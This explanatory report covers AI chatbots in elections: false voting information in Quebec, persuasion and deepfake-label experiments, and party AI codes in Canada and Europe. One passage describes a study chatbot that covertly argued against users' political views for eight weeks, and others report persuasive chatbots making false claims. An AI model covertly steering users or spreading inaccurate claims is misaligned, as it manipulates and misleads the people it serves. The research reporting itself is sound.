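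In the summer surveys, 72 percent of Quebecers had little or no trust in what chatbots said about politics. But among those who had used chatbots for political information, 57 percent trusted the answers fairly well or a lot, compared with 15 percent of those who had not. The people most exposed to wrong answers were therefore also the most inclined to believe them. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or good experiences may lead them to trust the answers. Since 30 percent of Quebecers had used a chatbot for political information, about 17 percent had both used one and trusted it.

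### The hobby website

Taylor Owen, who teaches public policy at McGill, told the committee the study had found that 39 percent of ChatGPT's voting advice in the last three weeks of the campaign came from a single AI-built hobby website full of errors. The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026) reports the finding but does not name the site, give an example of its errors, or quote a reply from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

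"Voting advice" here could mean advice on how to vote, such as where to go and what identification to bring, or advice on which party to choose. The distinction matters because a wrong polling date could keep someone from voting, while a wrong account of a party's housing policy could lead them to vote for a different party. The French version of the story, La Presse Canadienne's *Des électeurs québécois ont reçu de fausses informations d'un agent conversationnel* (2026), uses the equally vague *conseils sur le vote*.

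It is also unclear from Owen's wording whether the 39 percent is a share of ChatGPT's answers or of the links in them. Suppose the researchers collected 100 answers, each with five links. If 39 of the answers included one link to the hobby site, the site would account for less than 8 percent of the links (39 out of 500). If it accounted for 39 percent of the links, ChatGPT would have cited it 195 times, and its influence would have been much greater.

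Neither count would mean that 39 percent of the advice was false, since a site with many errors can still have the right date for an election. Multiplying 39 percent by Bridgman's 40 percent would not show that about one voter in six was misinformed, because Bridgman's figure covers all chatbots and every kind of election question, while Owen's covers one chatbot, one kind of advice and three weeks. Outsiders cannot read private conversations, so the researchers presumably sent ChatGPT their own questions, and real voters may have asked about other things. Owen told the committee that a large number of people had "likely" received false information, a weaker claim than the headline on the English story.

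Blaine Calkins, a Conservative member of the committee, found the result "a little bit terrifying" and wondered what someone could do on purpose if this could happen by accident. Owen agreed that the question was urgent.

Obvia (2025), a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, described an investigation into a Russian network that published 3.6 million false articles in 2024. The ten chatbots most used in Western countries repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Obvia also reported on a false rumour from the 2025 federal election that the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was worth more than $20 million. The team of the programme *Les Décrypteurs* had traced it to Pierre Poilievre News, a website of unverified AI-generated articles. The rumour spread on social media, but a chatbot searching the web could have found the same page.

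### Why ChatGPT used it

Bridgman blamed a shortage of better sources. He said almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked AI chatbots from collecting their content, so the chatbots were "going elsewhere for information".

A language model learns from text collected months earlier, so it lacks information about recent events such as last week's leaders' debate. A chatbot with web access runs a search, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer based on them. News outlets can block crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for AI companies, and the search then returns only pages from sites that allow them. A hobbyist's election site that allows all crawlers can therefore become a main source, although few people would have chosen it over a newspaper.

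This explains why journalism was missing but not why ChatGPT used the hobby site rather than other open pages. Élections Québec and the parties want people to read their websites, so they have little reason to block anyone. The questions may have called for a comparison of the parties. Élections Québec has to stay neutral and doesn't publish such comparisons, and each party's site mainly covers its own policies. In that case, a site that set out all the parties' positions would have had little competition. If the questions were about where and when to vote, ChatGPT's use of the hobby site is much harder to justify.

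Newsrooms had understandable reasons to keep AI companies out. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), published earlier that year, tested how AI models use Canadian journalism. Of the models' answers, 52 percent linked to a Canadian site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When asked directly for the outlet's name, the models gave it 74 to 97 percent of the time.

The audit also found that models readily covered paywalled stories and even cited the paywalled pages. This is slightly at odds with the October testimony. However, paywalls are meant for human readers and blocking crawlers is a separate step, so a model might get past an outlet's paywall but not its crawler block.

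A small test from November suggests that the blocking was less complete than Bridgman's remark implies, or at least mattered less for other topics. *Les réponses des robots conversationnels sur l'actualité au Québec* (White, 2026) describes an analysis by the firm Stellarcast, for which White wrote ten questions on recent news, including a hockey trade and the PQ. Of the French answers that cited sources, 80 percent cited at least one French-language Quebec outlet. But an answer needed to cite only one such outlet to count, so most newsrooms could still have been blocking crawlers.

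In English, the share was only 34 percent. Some of the English answers may have relied on Montreal's English-language media, which the measure does not count. Still, the gap is worrying because English-speaking voters had an extra reason to ask a chatbot. For the first time in a general election, Élections Québec planned to send voters information in French only, with a QR code for the English version, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory.

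### Tests in other elections

Chatbots have also made election mistakes outside Quebec, in places where nobody has blamed newsrooms for blocking them. Before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, chatbots gave the wrong date for the vote and wrong information about what voters had to bring. The news aggregator Pulse Augur quotes these examples from *Electoral Hallucinations*, a May 2026 report by the British think tank Demos.

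Before the 2026 U.S. midterms, States United, a group that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI with common questions about registration, polling places, dates, mail voting, candidates and counting. It checked whether the answers directed people to their state's official election website. CyberScoop, reporting on what appears to be the same study, noted real progress but said that ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time, and that fewer than 40 percent of answers linked to the state's election website.

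Omissions from a list of candidates are easy to miss because every name on it may be correct. Chatbot answers in the United States tended to leave out candidates from smaller parties. Similar omissions would distort the choice much more in Quebec, where five parties each won close to or more than a tenth of the vote.

Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots and found 90 percent of answers about the US midterms flawed. According to *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, which was written by one of Forum AI's experts, an answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly toward one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. An accurate answer that cited one such outlet would fail. The 90 percent therefore can't be compared with Owen's 39 percent to judge whether American or Quebec voters were worse off.

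*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), by the civil liberties group Liberties, tested more directly whether chatbots can tell people whom to vote for. It used questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian website that matches voters with parties. Liberties wrote five sets of beliefs, each matching one party's positions so that there was a right answer, and gave them to ChatGPT and Gemini. It asked which party a person with those beliefs should support, then asked for a percentage match with every party. Neither chatbot gave reliable guidance. Liberties also objected that the answers were unstable and sounded authoritative even though users could not see the reasoning behind them.

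Quebec has its own website for matching voters with parties, the Boussole électorale, and some people also complained that it placed Québec solidaire too far left or the Parti Québécois too near an extreme on identity. They could dispute these placements publicly because the site shows them to everyone. If ChatGPT misplaces a party in a private conversation, the party may never find out.

### Who could prevent it

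Parties can do only a little about chatbots' mistakes. Each party could publish its platform as plain web pages that crawlers can read, ask chatbots about its policies during the campaign, and report mistakes to the chatbot companies. Parties have less reason to report mistakes that flatter them.

A party could also deliberately do what the hobbyist did by accident and fill a website with AI-written pages for chatbots to find. A signatory would break the code if the pages were meant to deceive voters, but the code would allow a site of true but one-sided statements. The party would have to mark the pages as its own, but the mark would disappear once a chatbot rewrote them, and voters might mistake the answer for a neutral summary.

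AI companies have the most control because they decide how their systems choose between sources. They could favour official sites for questions about voting procedure and tell users when an answer depends heavily on one obscure page. The CEST's proposed referral duty would cover a question about polling places, but not a request to compare housing policies.

Brazil appears to go further by banning chatbots from recommending candidates. *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that chatbots did so before the 2026 elections, in violation of electoral law. Such a ban is easier to state than a duty to be accurate, but a chatbot that obeys it can still steer people by describing one party badly.

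News outlets could open their election guides to crawlers and keep the rest of their work closed. This would be a public service, but it would also give the guides to companies whose products often don't name the outlets. It seems reasonable for the outlets to ask for credit, and perhaps payment, in return.

Quebec's 2025 offences for election disinformation would not solve the problem, because prosecutors have to prove intent. Owen found "nothing nefarious" in what the hobbyist did. Élections Québec could test the main chatbots during a campaign and publish corrections on voting procedure without taking sides. Correcting what chatbots say about party policy would be riskier for a neutral agency, and journalists are better placed to do it.

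Lin notes in *La réglementation des agents conversationnels d'IA*, a brief for the Montreal AI institute Mila, that the office of the federal elections commissioner rated AI a "high" risk in February 2025 and expected complaints about it. When the Commons committee considered Bill C-25, the political scientist Chris Tenove compared the bill to "a security patch", according to the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*. The hearing with Bridgman and Owen opened the same committee's new study of AI and democratic institutions. The federal government does not run Quebec's elections, but Quebecers who vote in federal elections can use the same chatbots.

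## How far AI messages and labels affect voters

Parties can also use chatbots to argue for their own candidates. During the 2025 Canadian federal election, researchers tested how well this works by having voters chat online for six to ten minutes with an AI that favoured either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. One voter in 11 switched to Carney after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, and one in 13 switched to Poilievre after talking with the pro-Poilievre one. Hause Lin, the experiment's lead author, gives these figures in *Réglementer la persuasion par l'IA*, the Mila brief on chatbots and federal election law.

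The code would allow a Quebec party to run a chatbot like this, provided the party labelled unchecked replies and did not deceive or manipulate voters.

### What the federal experiment measured

The experiment measured how these people said they intended to vote, although Lin writes in the brief's summary that they changed their vote. Lin puts the shift at about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for television and online advertising.

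The same team ran a similar experiment on the 2024 US presidential election and found a smaller effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is not directly comparable with the Canadian figures, which count people who changed sides. An average rise of three points could mean that everyone warmed slightly to a candidate without changing sides. Americans may also have had firmer opinions of Trump than Canadians had of Carney, who was new to electoral politics.

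*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, another commentary, reports that the experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland involved more than 5,800 people in total. That leaves about 3,500 for Canada and Poland together, which is a decent sample size for experiments of this kind.

The chatbots were more persuasive with people who opposed their candidate than with existing supporters, and when they discussed policy instead of personality. Giving factual information was among the most effective of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers compared. Emotional appeals worked less well. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

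Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in every country the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more false claims, even though the researchers had instructed all the chatbots to stick to facts. A party that gave its chatbot the same instruction could therefore spread false claims without breaking the promise in the code, which covers only intentional deception.

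Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, the publisher's news service. Knowing this did not make them immune. Lin wants every partisan chatbot to carry a permanent notice that it is an AI and who sponsors it. This would be fair to voters, but the experiment suggests that the chatbots would still persuade many of them.

### AI against skilled persuaders

AI also outperforms expert persuaders, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

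| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | How much more AI produced (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and were paid to research them in advance. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

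The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words every minute and a half. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. Under the limit, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more people.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner was making things up had almost no relation to how much the partner got wrong. A party that keeps its promise not to deceive voters therefore gives up little persuasive power per claim, but it loses time. Somebody has to check the 37 claims, while a rival that skips this step can send them immediately. An earlier study, which Vargiu and Nai also describe, found a similar conflict. The settings that made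 AI most persuasive, with an average shift of 16 points, also made it less accurate.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and asked whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Donating part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote, but it is an action rather than a survey answer.

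Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A conversation in the last week of a campaign should therefore matter much more than the same conversation the previous winter.

Parties already pay for advertising, so it may be a more useful comparison for them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, later tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Better models are the most likely explanation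 for the change.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The people in these experiments had agreed to have a political conversation, usually for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

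After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when it fit the conversation, such as when a user asked about jobs. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

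Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The plausible range for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it doesn't rule out zero effect. A more precise scale that combined three questions did show a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason was that the chatbot had few openings. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage the topic. But users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded, so rarity was not the whole explanation.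 A passing remark is probably also much weaker than a proper argument. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

A Quebec party would have even fewer opportunities to persuade voters through a chatbot. Hardly anyone would use a party's chatbot for everyday tasks, so it could rarely slip an argument into an ordinary conversation. The party would have to text voters or wait for them to visit its website, and many visitors would already support it. The chatbot's partisanship would also be obvious. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's attempts to correct mistaken beliefs about economics and found that it persuaded people less when they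 thought it was politically biased. If that applies to campaigns, telling voters which party runs a chatbot may weaken its influence more than telling them it is an AI.

Political conversations are rare on general chatbots as well. In late September 2026, with the US midterms approaching, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues. In about 0.01 percent, users asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible with the McGill estimate that 40 percent of Quebec voters asked chatbots for election information, because that estimate measures a share of voters rather than a share of conversations. Someone who had 200 conversations during a campaign, one of them about the election, would count as a user in the McGill estimate even though the election was the subject of only 0.5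 percent of their conversations.

### Deepfakes and warnings

A deepfake can deceive someone in a minute, without any conversation. Some research has found that people do no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimate their own ability, according to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed some people a real video and others a deepfake with the same script, then asked whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). Viewers who got no warning gave the two videos similar ratings near the middle of the scale, averaging 0.33 for the real video and 0.27 for the deepfake.

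Clark and Lewandowsky mainly wanted to know whether a warning reduces a deepfake's influence on viewers. In one experiment, viewers watched a fictional local official admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In another, a fictional vegan influencer admitted that she had been seen eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and in the bribery experiment others read only that deepfakes exist. The table shows the percentage of viewers who believed the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

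| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribery confession | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Real bribery confession | 89.7 | 82.1 | 65.8 |
| Fake confession about meat | 87.5 | Not tested | 56.0 |
| Real confession about meat | 83.3 | Not tested | 78.9 |

When noise from a slot machine drowned out the official's confession, only 10.4 percent thought the video showed he was guilty. A specific warning therefore removed about half of the fake's influence. Disbelief in the warning only partly explains the influence that remained. In an earlier version of the bribery experiment, 28 of the 52 viewers who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty.

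Each figure in the table comes from only 34 to 60 people, so the percentages could easily be off by 10 points or more. The characters were also fictional, so viewers may have treated the confession as part of a story, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule out. By contrast, a voter watching a fake video of Quebec's premier would already know a good deal about her and could look for a denial.

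*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. In the deepfake, an invented witness accused a fictional local politician of driving away from a crash. The warning again reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who had seen the warning and the video still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. Even when the researchers also described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, about half of the video's effect remained. The researchers pointed out that they displayed their warning alone for at least five seconds, whereas people can easily miss a label on social media.

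These results suggest that the code's promise not to make deceptive deepfakes is better than any promise to label them. They also make it harder to excuse a party that publishes a realistic fake of a rival labelled "made with AI", because many viewers would believe the label and still think worse of the rival.

Warnings can also make people discount true information. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told viewers that the real bribery video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it to find the official guilty fell from 90 to 66 percent. This supports the CEST's worry about the liar's dividend. The general warning made viewers less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. If a party tries to keep its promise to encourage critical thinking by telling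 voters to beware of deepfakes, it might therefore do more harm than good.

### What labels do to honest messages

Most messages that a party would label under the code are texts, chatbot replies and images that may be truthful, rather than deepfakes. For text, a label seems to make little difference to persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave more than 1,500 people an AI-written message about one of four public policies. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, whatever the label. Most participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief does not explain the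 result.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people think an article about a policy was less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy. The label had no detectable effect on whether they supported the policy. The two studies are reasonably consistent, since a reader can doubt some of an article's facts and still find its argument convincing.

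*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people on political news posts illustrated with AI images. Labelling the images made them seem less authentic, as intended, but it also made people less willing to believe or share the posts, even when the claims in them were true. If a party used a labelled AI image to illustrate an accurate post about hospital waiting times, some readers might be less likely to believe the post.

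Labelling only some images also makes the others look more genuine. Pawelczyk and Dimmery (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured this in Germany with mock Instagram posts. A label made AI images seem less authentic by 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Seeing labels on some posts made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much.

A fifth of a small effect is not much, but it works against the code. A party that labels its AI images makes its own posts less believable and gives a slight advantage to a rival that labels nothing. The code's exception for human approval makes this worse, because signatories may leave most of their own AI images unlabelled too. A wider labelling rule that covered every party, like the CEST's, would reduce the problem, but it could not make anonymous accounts comply.

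People also suspect unlabelled images of being AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who believed they were looking at an AI image rated the news outlet's quality about 10 points lower, even if the photograph was real, and labels did little to correct their mistakes. This gives parties a good reason to put provenance marks on their real photographs. But the marks would help only if voters noticed and believed them, and the warning experiments give little reason to expect that.

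### Why a large effect can leave a result unchanged

Agence Science-Presse found that nobody had yet tied AI misuse to the result of any election, including Quebec's. Obvia's *Disinformation, Microtargeting, and AI* (2025) reports that the first analyses of the 2025 federal campaign suggested AI content had misled few voters. It also describes how Romania had to annul and rerun its presidential election after a massive Russian influence campaign on TikTok. The annulment does not show how many votes the campaign changed, or how many of those changes were due to AI.

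The experiments measure how much a message affects someone who receives it. An election result also depends on how many people receive it, whether the effect lasts until they vote, and how close the race is. The votes a party gains in a district are roughly

votes gained = *N* × *r* × *s* × *k*

where *N* is the number of people who vote, *r* is the share of them the party reaches, *s* is the share of those who switch to the party, and *k* is the share of the switchers who still feel the same way on polling day.

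The numbers in this example are invented, although the experiments suggested some of them. Suppose 30,000 people vote in a district and 5 percent of them, or 1,500, have a persuasive conversation with a party's chatbot. If 8 percent of these switch to the party, it gains 120 supporters. If only a third of the 120 still support it on polling day, it gains 40 votes. If all 40 come from the party's main rival, the gap between the two changes by 80 votes, because each switch adds one vote to one side and removes one from the other.

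| Invented case | Reached | Switch | Still switched on polling day | Votes gained | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 8% | One third | 40 | 80 |
| The same chats just before the vote | 5% | 8% | All | 120 | 240 |
| Ten times as many chats | 50% | 8% | One third | 400 | 800 |
| Covert hints in a popular chatbot | 50% | 1% | All | 150 | 300 |

In all four cases, a candidate who was ahead by 1,500 votes, or five percentage points, would still win, while one who was ahead by 60 votes would lose. The last row also shows that a weak effect can be worrying if it reaches many voters. A company whose chatbot half the voters use could change more votes with hints than a party could with strong arguments that few people read, and the code does not apply to the company.

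The first row probably overstates the party's gain, because it assumes that 1,500 people in one district would spend several minutes arguing with a party's chatbot and would be as easy to persuade as paid participants. People who choose to talk about politics tend to be politically engaged, and their opinions are usually harder to change.

Even if the effect were real, it would be almost impossible to detect. Across 127 districts like this one, the party would gain 5,080 votes out of 3.81 million, or 0.13 percent. A poll would need roughly half a million respondents to have a margin of error that small. Analysts could not find the effect in the official results either, since they would not know how each district would have voted without the chatbot. The lack of a proven case therefore makes a swing of several points unlikely, but it is almost no evidence for or against a swing of a tenth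 of a point.

Such a small swing would rarely matter in a province-wide count, but Quebec elects its members by district. If five of the seats the PQ lost had been close enough, a few dozen votes in each could have given it a majority.

Rival parties can also cancel out each other's gains. If two parties ran equally persuasive chatbots and each won 40 votes from the other in every district, more than 10,000 people across Quebec would have changed their vote, but the result would be the same as if neither party had used AI.

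## Whether parties keep such pledges elsewhere

If rival parties' gains from AI cancel out, they lose little by agreeing to limit its use, provided each keeps its word. Parties in several countries have made such agreements. Researchers have compared what parties posted online with two of these agreements, for the 2024 European Parliament election and Germany's 2025 federal election. In both cases, they found signatories using AI images without the labels they had promised.

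### A first in Canada?

British Columbia already had a voluntary party code that mentions AI, although Catherine Régis reportedly described the Quebec code as a first in Canada and rare elsewhere. Elections BC (2022), which runs the province's elections, announced the British Columbia code in March of that year, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The New Democrats, Liberals and Greens helped to develop it, according to North Shore News' *B.C. releases code of conduct to protect voters' privacy during elections*.

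The *Political Campaign Activity Code of Practice* from the province's privacy commissioner (OIPC) contains ten promises, mostly about privacy and fair play. People who sign it promise never to pass off an AI system as a human. They also agree to disclose any use of analytical modelling to predict information about individuals, and to let people see and correct the predictions. The Quebec code has no clause on such predictions, so the older code protects voters better in this respect. Quebec's does appear to be the first Canadian party code devoted to AI, which may be what Régis meant.

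It is hard to tell whether the British Columbia code worked. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) monitored the province's 2024 election and found little misinformation during the official campaign, then a marked rise in posts questioning the election's integrity from polling day. But a party could have hidden its predictions about voters without spreading misinformation.

The claim that such codes are rare elsewhere is better supported. Most of the foreign examples below are general agreements on fair campaigning with a few lines on AI. In Britain, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge urged party leaders to sign a code on generative AI, and had to repeat the request the day after the prime minister called the 2024 election. New Zealand's main parties agreed before their 2026 election that nobody should use AI to deceive voters, but 1News' *Election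 2026* (2026) found that each had its own policy. Some ruled out generative AI entirely, while others accepted labelled uses or wanted humans to stay in control. Quebec's parties disagreed in much the same way, although four of them had endorsed a common text.

### The Swiss parties that refused

The closest precedent is a code on AI that five Swiss parties signed before the federal election of 22 October 2023. The signatories were the Social Democrats, the Centre, the Greens, the Liberal Greens and the small Protestant Party. Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections* (2023) reports that they promised to declare any use of AI in their posters and advertisements, and not to use it at all in campaigns that attack opponents. They also asked their cantonal branches to do the same.

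Two parties on the right did not join the code. The Radical-Liberals (FDP) thought it "absurd" to ban AI from negative campaigns when Photoshop could produce the same effects, but promised separately to avoid abusive uses such as deepfakes. The Swiss People's Party made no promise, and its general secretary, Peter Keller, said that the boundaries of negative campaigning were blurred and that anyone who used AI crudely would get caught and face the consequences. The party also questioned who would monitor the code, according to The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties* (2023). Franz Grüter, one of its members of parliament, told Swissinfo (2023) that a code between parties would not stop private individuals from running negative campaigns.

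The Photoshop objection is good, and it also applies to Quebec, where a party that endorses the code can still deceive voters with ordinary editing software. Keller's faith in exposure is less convincing, because careful users of AI are harder to catch than crude ones and more likely to fool voters.

The FDP had a more practical reason for caution. In early July 2023 it had become the first Swiss party to launch a poster campaign with an AI-generated photograph, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023). As in Quebec, a party with an evident interest in using AI declined to sign. If codes mostly attract parties that have little use for AI, good behaviour by the signatories would be weak evidence that the code had restrained them. It is unclear how well the five Swiss parties kept their promises.

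### The European code of 2024

European political parties are federations of national parties with similar views. Ten of them signed a code on 9 April 2024, two months before the European Parliament election. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, an intergovernmental organisation based in Stockholm, had developed it with the parties and the European Commission.

International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) allows AI-generated content only "when clearly labelled". Unlike the Quebec code, it makes no exception for content that a person has approved. Signatories also promised to cooperate with independent observers, remove offending content without delay and hold a review after the election.

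One of the ten, Identity and Democracy, was a far-right federation that included France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega. It signed on the day of the ceremony but did not take full part, according to the German news agency dpa. *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), by the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports dozens of AI images in the federation's online posts, only one of them labelled. The images showed migrants "invading" Europe, farmers protesting and politicians in an unflattering light.

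DFRLab went too far in concluding that nearly all these posts violated the code, because its examples start in autumn 2023, before Identity and Democracy signed it. Even the three posters it singled out, which urged members of the European Parliament to abstain on a migration pact, may have appeared before the signing on 9 April, since the Parliament voted on the pact the next day. But if the party left unlabelled images online after signing, it broke its promise to remove them. Nothing in this record suggests that signing the code changed the party's habits.

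The code also bound only European parties and the national members that signed it separately. Only seven national parties had signed, and neither Lega nor Rassemblement National was among them. Lega and its leader, Italy's deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini, published 19 posts with apparently unmarked AI images between 22 May and 9 June, according to Alliance4Europe's *Salvini and Lega’s electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images*. One post by Salvini, with an AI image of a pregnant man, had 612,000 views. The European parties had made the promise, but national parties ran most of the campaign. Quebec avoided this problem because the four signatories run their own campaigns.

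When DFRLab published its findings on 11 June, two days after the vote, Identity and Democracy had faced no known consequences. Rassemblement National had just won 31.5 percent of the French vote, more than any other party. That October, ANSA (2024), an Italian news agency, quoted a study's finding that voluntary agreements by parties and technology companies "have not prevented the sharing of political deepfakes". That is a harsh test, since parties' promises could not stop everyone else from sharing deepfakes. The signatories' record on labels is more damaging because they could have added the labels themselves.

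### Germany's fair-campaign agreement

Six German parties signed a fairness agreement on 22 December 2024, two months before the federal election. They were the Social Democrats (SPD), the Christian Democrats (CDU), the CDU's Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Greens, the Free Democrats and the Left. The left-wing populist Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) refused to sign, and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was not involved, according to The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024). The signatories did not want to include the AfD, and the agreement rules out any cooperation with it.

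The SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024) requires every AI-generated image, video or recording to carry the words *KI-generierter Inhalt* ("AI-generated content"), in a form that viewers cannot overlook or separate from the content. The parties also promised not to use deepfakes to attribute statements to rivals who had not made them, and not to target voters by religion or sexual identity. A party that noticed a breach was supposed to raise it through the parties' managers, and there was no outside monitor.

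Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, examined almost 1,900 images and videos that the main parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the last six weeks of the campaign. They judged 68 to be entirely AI-generated, and none of the 68 had a label.

| Instagram accounts | Signed the agreement | AI images found | With a label |
|---|---|---|---|
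| AfD | No | 39 | 0 |
| BSW | No | 3 | 0 |
| CSU | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| CDU, SPD, Greens, Free Democrats and Left combined | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| SPD's youth organisation | Its parent party did | 13 | 0 |
| Left's youth organisation | Its parent party did | 2 | 0 |

The figure for the five combined parties is the party total of 53 minus the AfD, BSW and CSU images. Signatories' own accounts therefore published 11 AI images, and they broke the labelling promise every time. They had made that promise only three weeks before the study period began. It is less clear whether it also bound their youth organisations.

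Geise and colleagues identified the images by eye, looking for signs such as strange textures and extra fingers. They tried to confirm their judgements with two detection programs, which score an image from 0 (probably real) to 1 (probably AI). The median score for the suspected images was 0.77 on one program and 0.02 on the other, so the researchers stopped relying on the programs. They may have missed convincing AI images or mistaken a few real ones for fakes. But they are unlikely to have overlooked many labelled images, because those would have been the easiest to recognise.

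Most of these breaches look like carelessness. The CSU's images were mainly about the economy and internal security, and one from the SPD's youth organisation advertised punctual public transport with a girl whose face was slightly wrong. These are far less serious than a fake speech by a rival. However, nearly three quarters of all 68 images looked like photographs, and many showed invented "ordinary citizens" whom a voter could easily have taken for real supporters.

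### How the wording compares

The European and German researchers could find breaches because it was simple to check whether an AI image had a label. Under the Quebec code, the CSU could have defended all eight images by saying that someone in its office had approved them.

NEOS (2025), a liberal Austrian party, published another agreement that parties drew up for Vienna's 2025 city election. It bans false, misleading or demeaning AI images, video and audio, but has no labelling rule. The table shows how the five texts would apply to three invented cases.

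| Code or agreement | An unlabelled AI photo of an invented nurse, approved by party staff | An obvious AI cartoon of a rival as a toddler, with a label | A stranger's fake recording of a rival, which the party knowingly shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Allowed unless the party means to deceive voters | Probably allowed | Allowed on a strict reading |
| Switzerland | Not allowed | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
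| European Parliament election | Not allowed | Probably allowed | Not allowed |
| Germany | Not allowed | Probably not allowed, as a personal insult | Not allowed |
| Vienna | Depends on whether it misleads | Not allowed if it demeans the rival | Not allowed |

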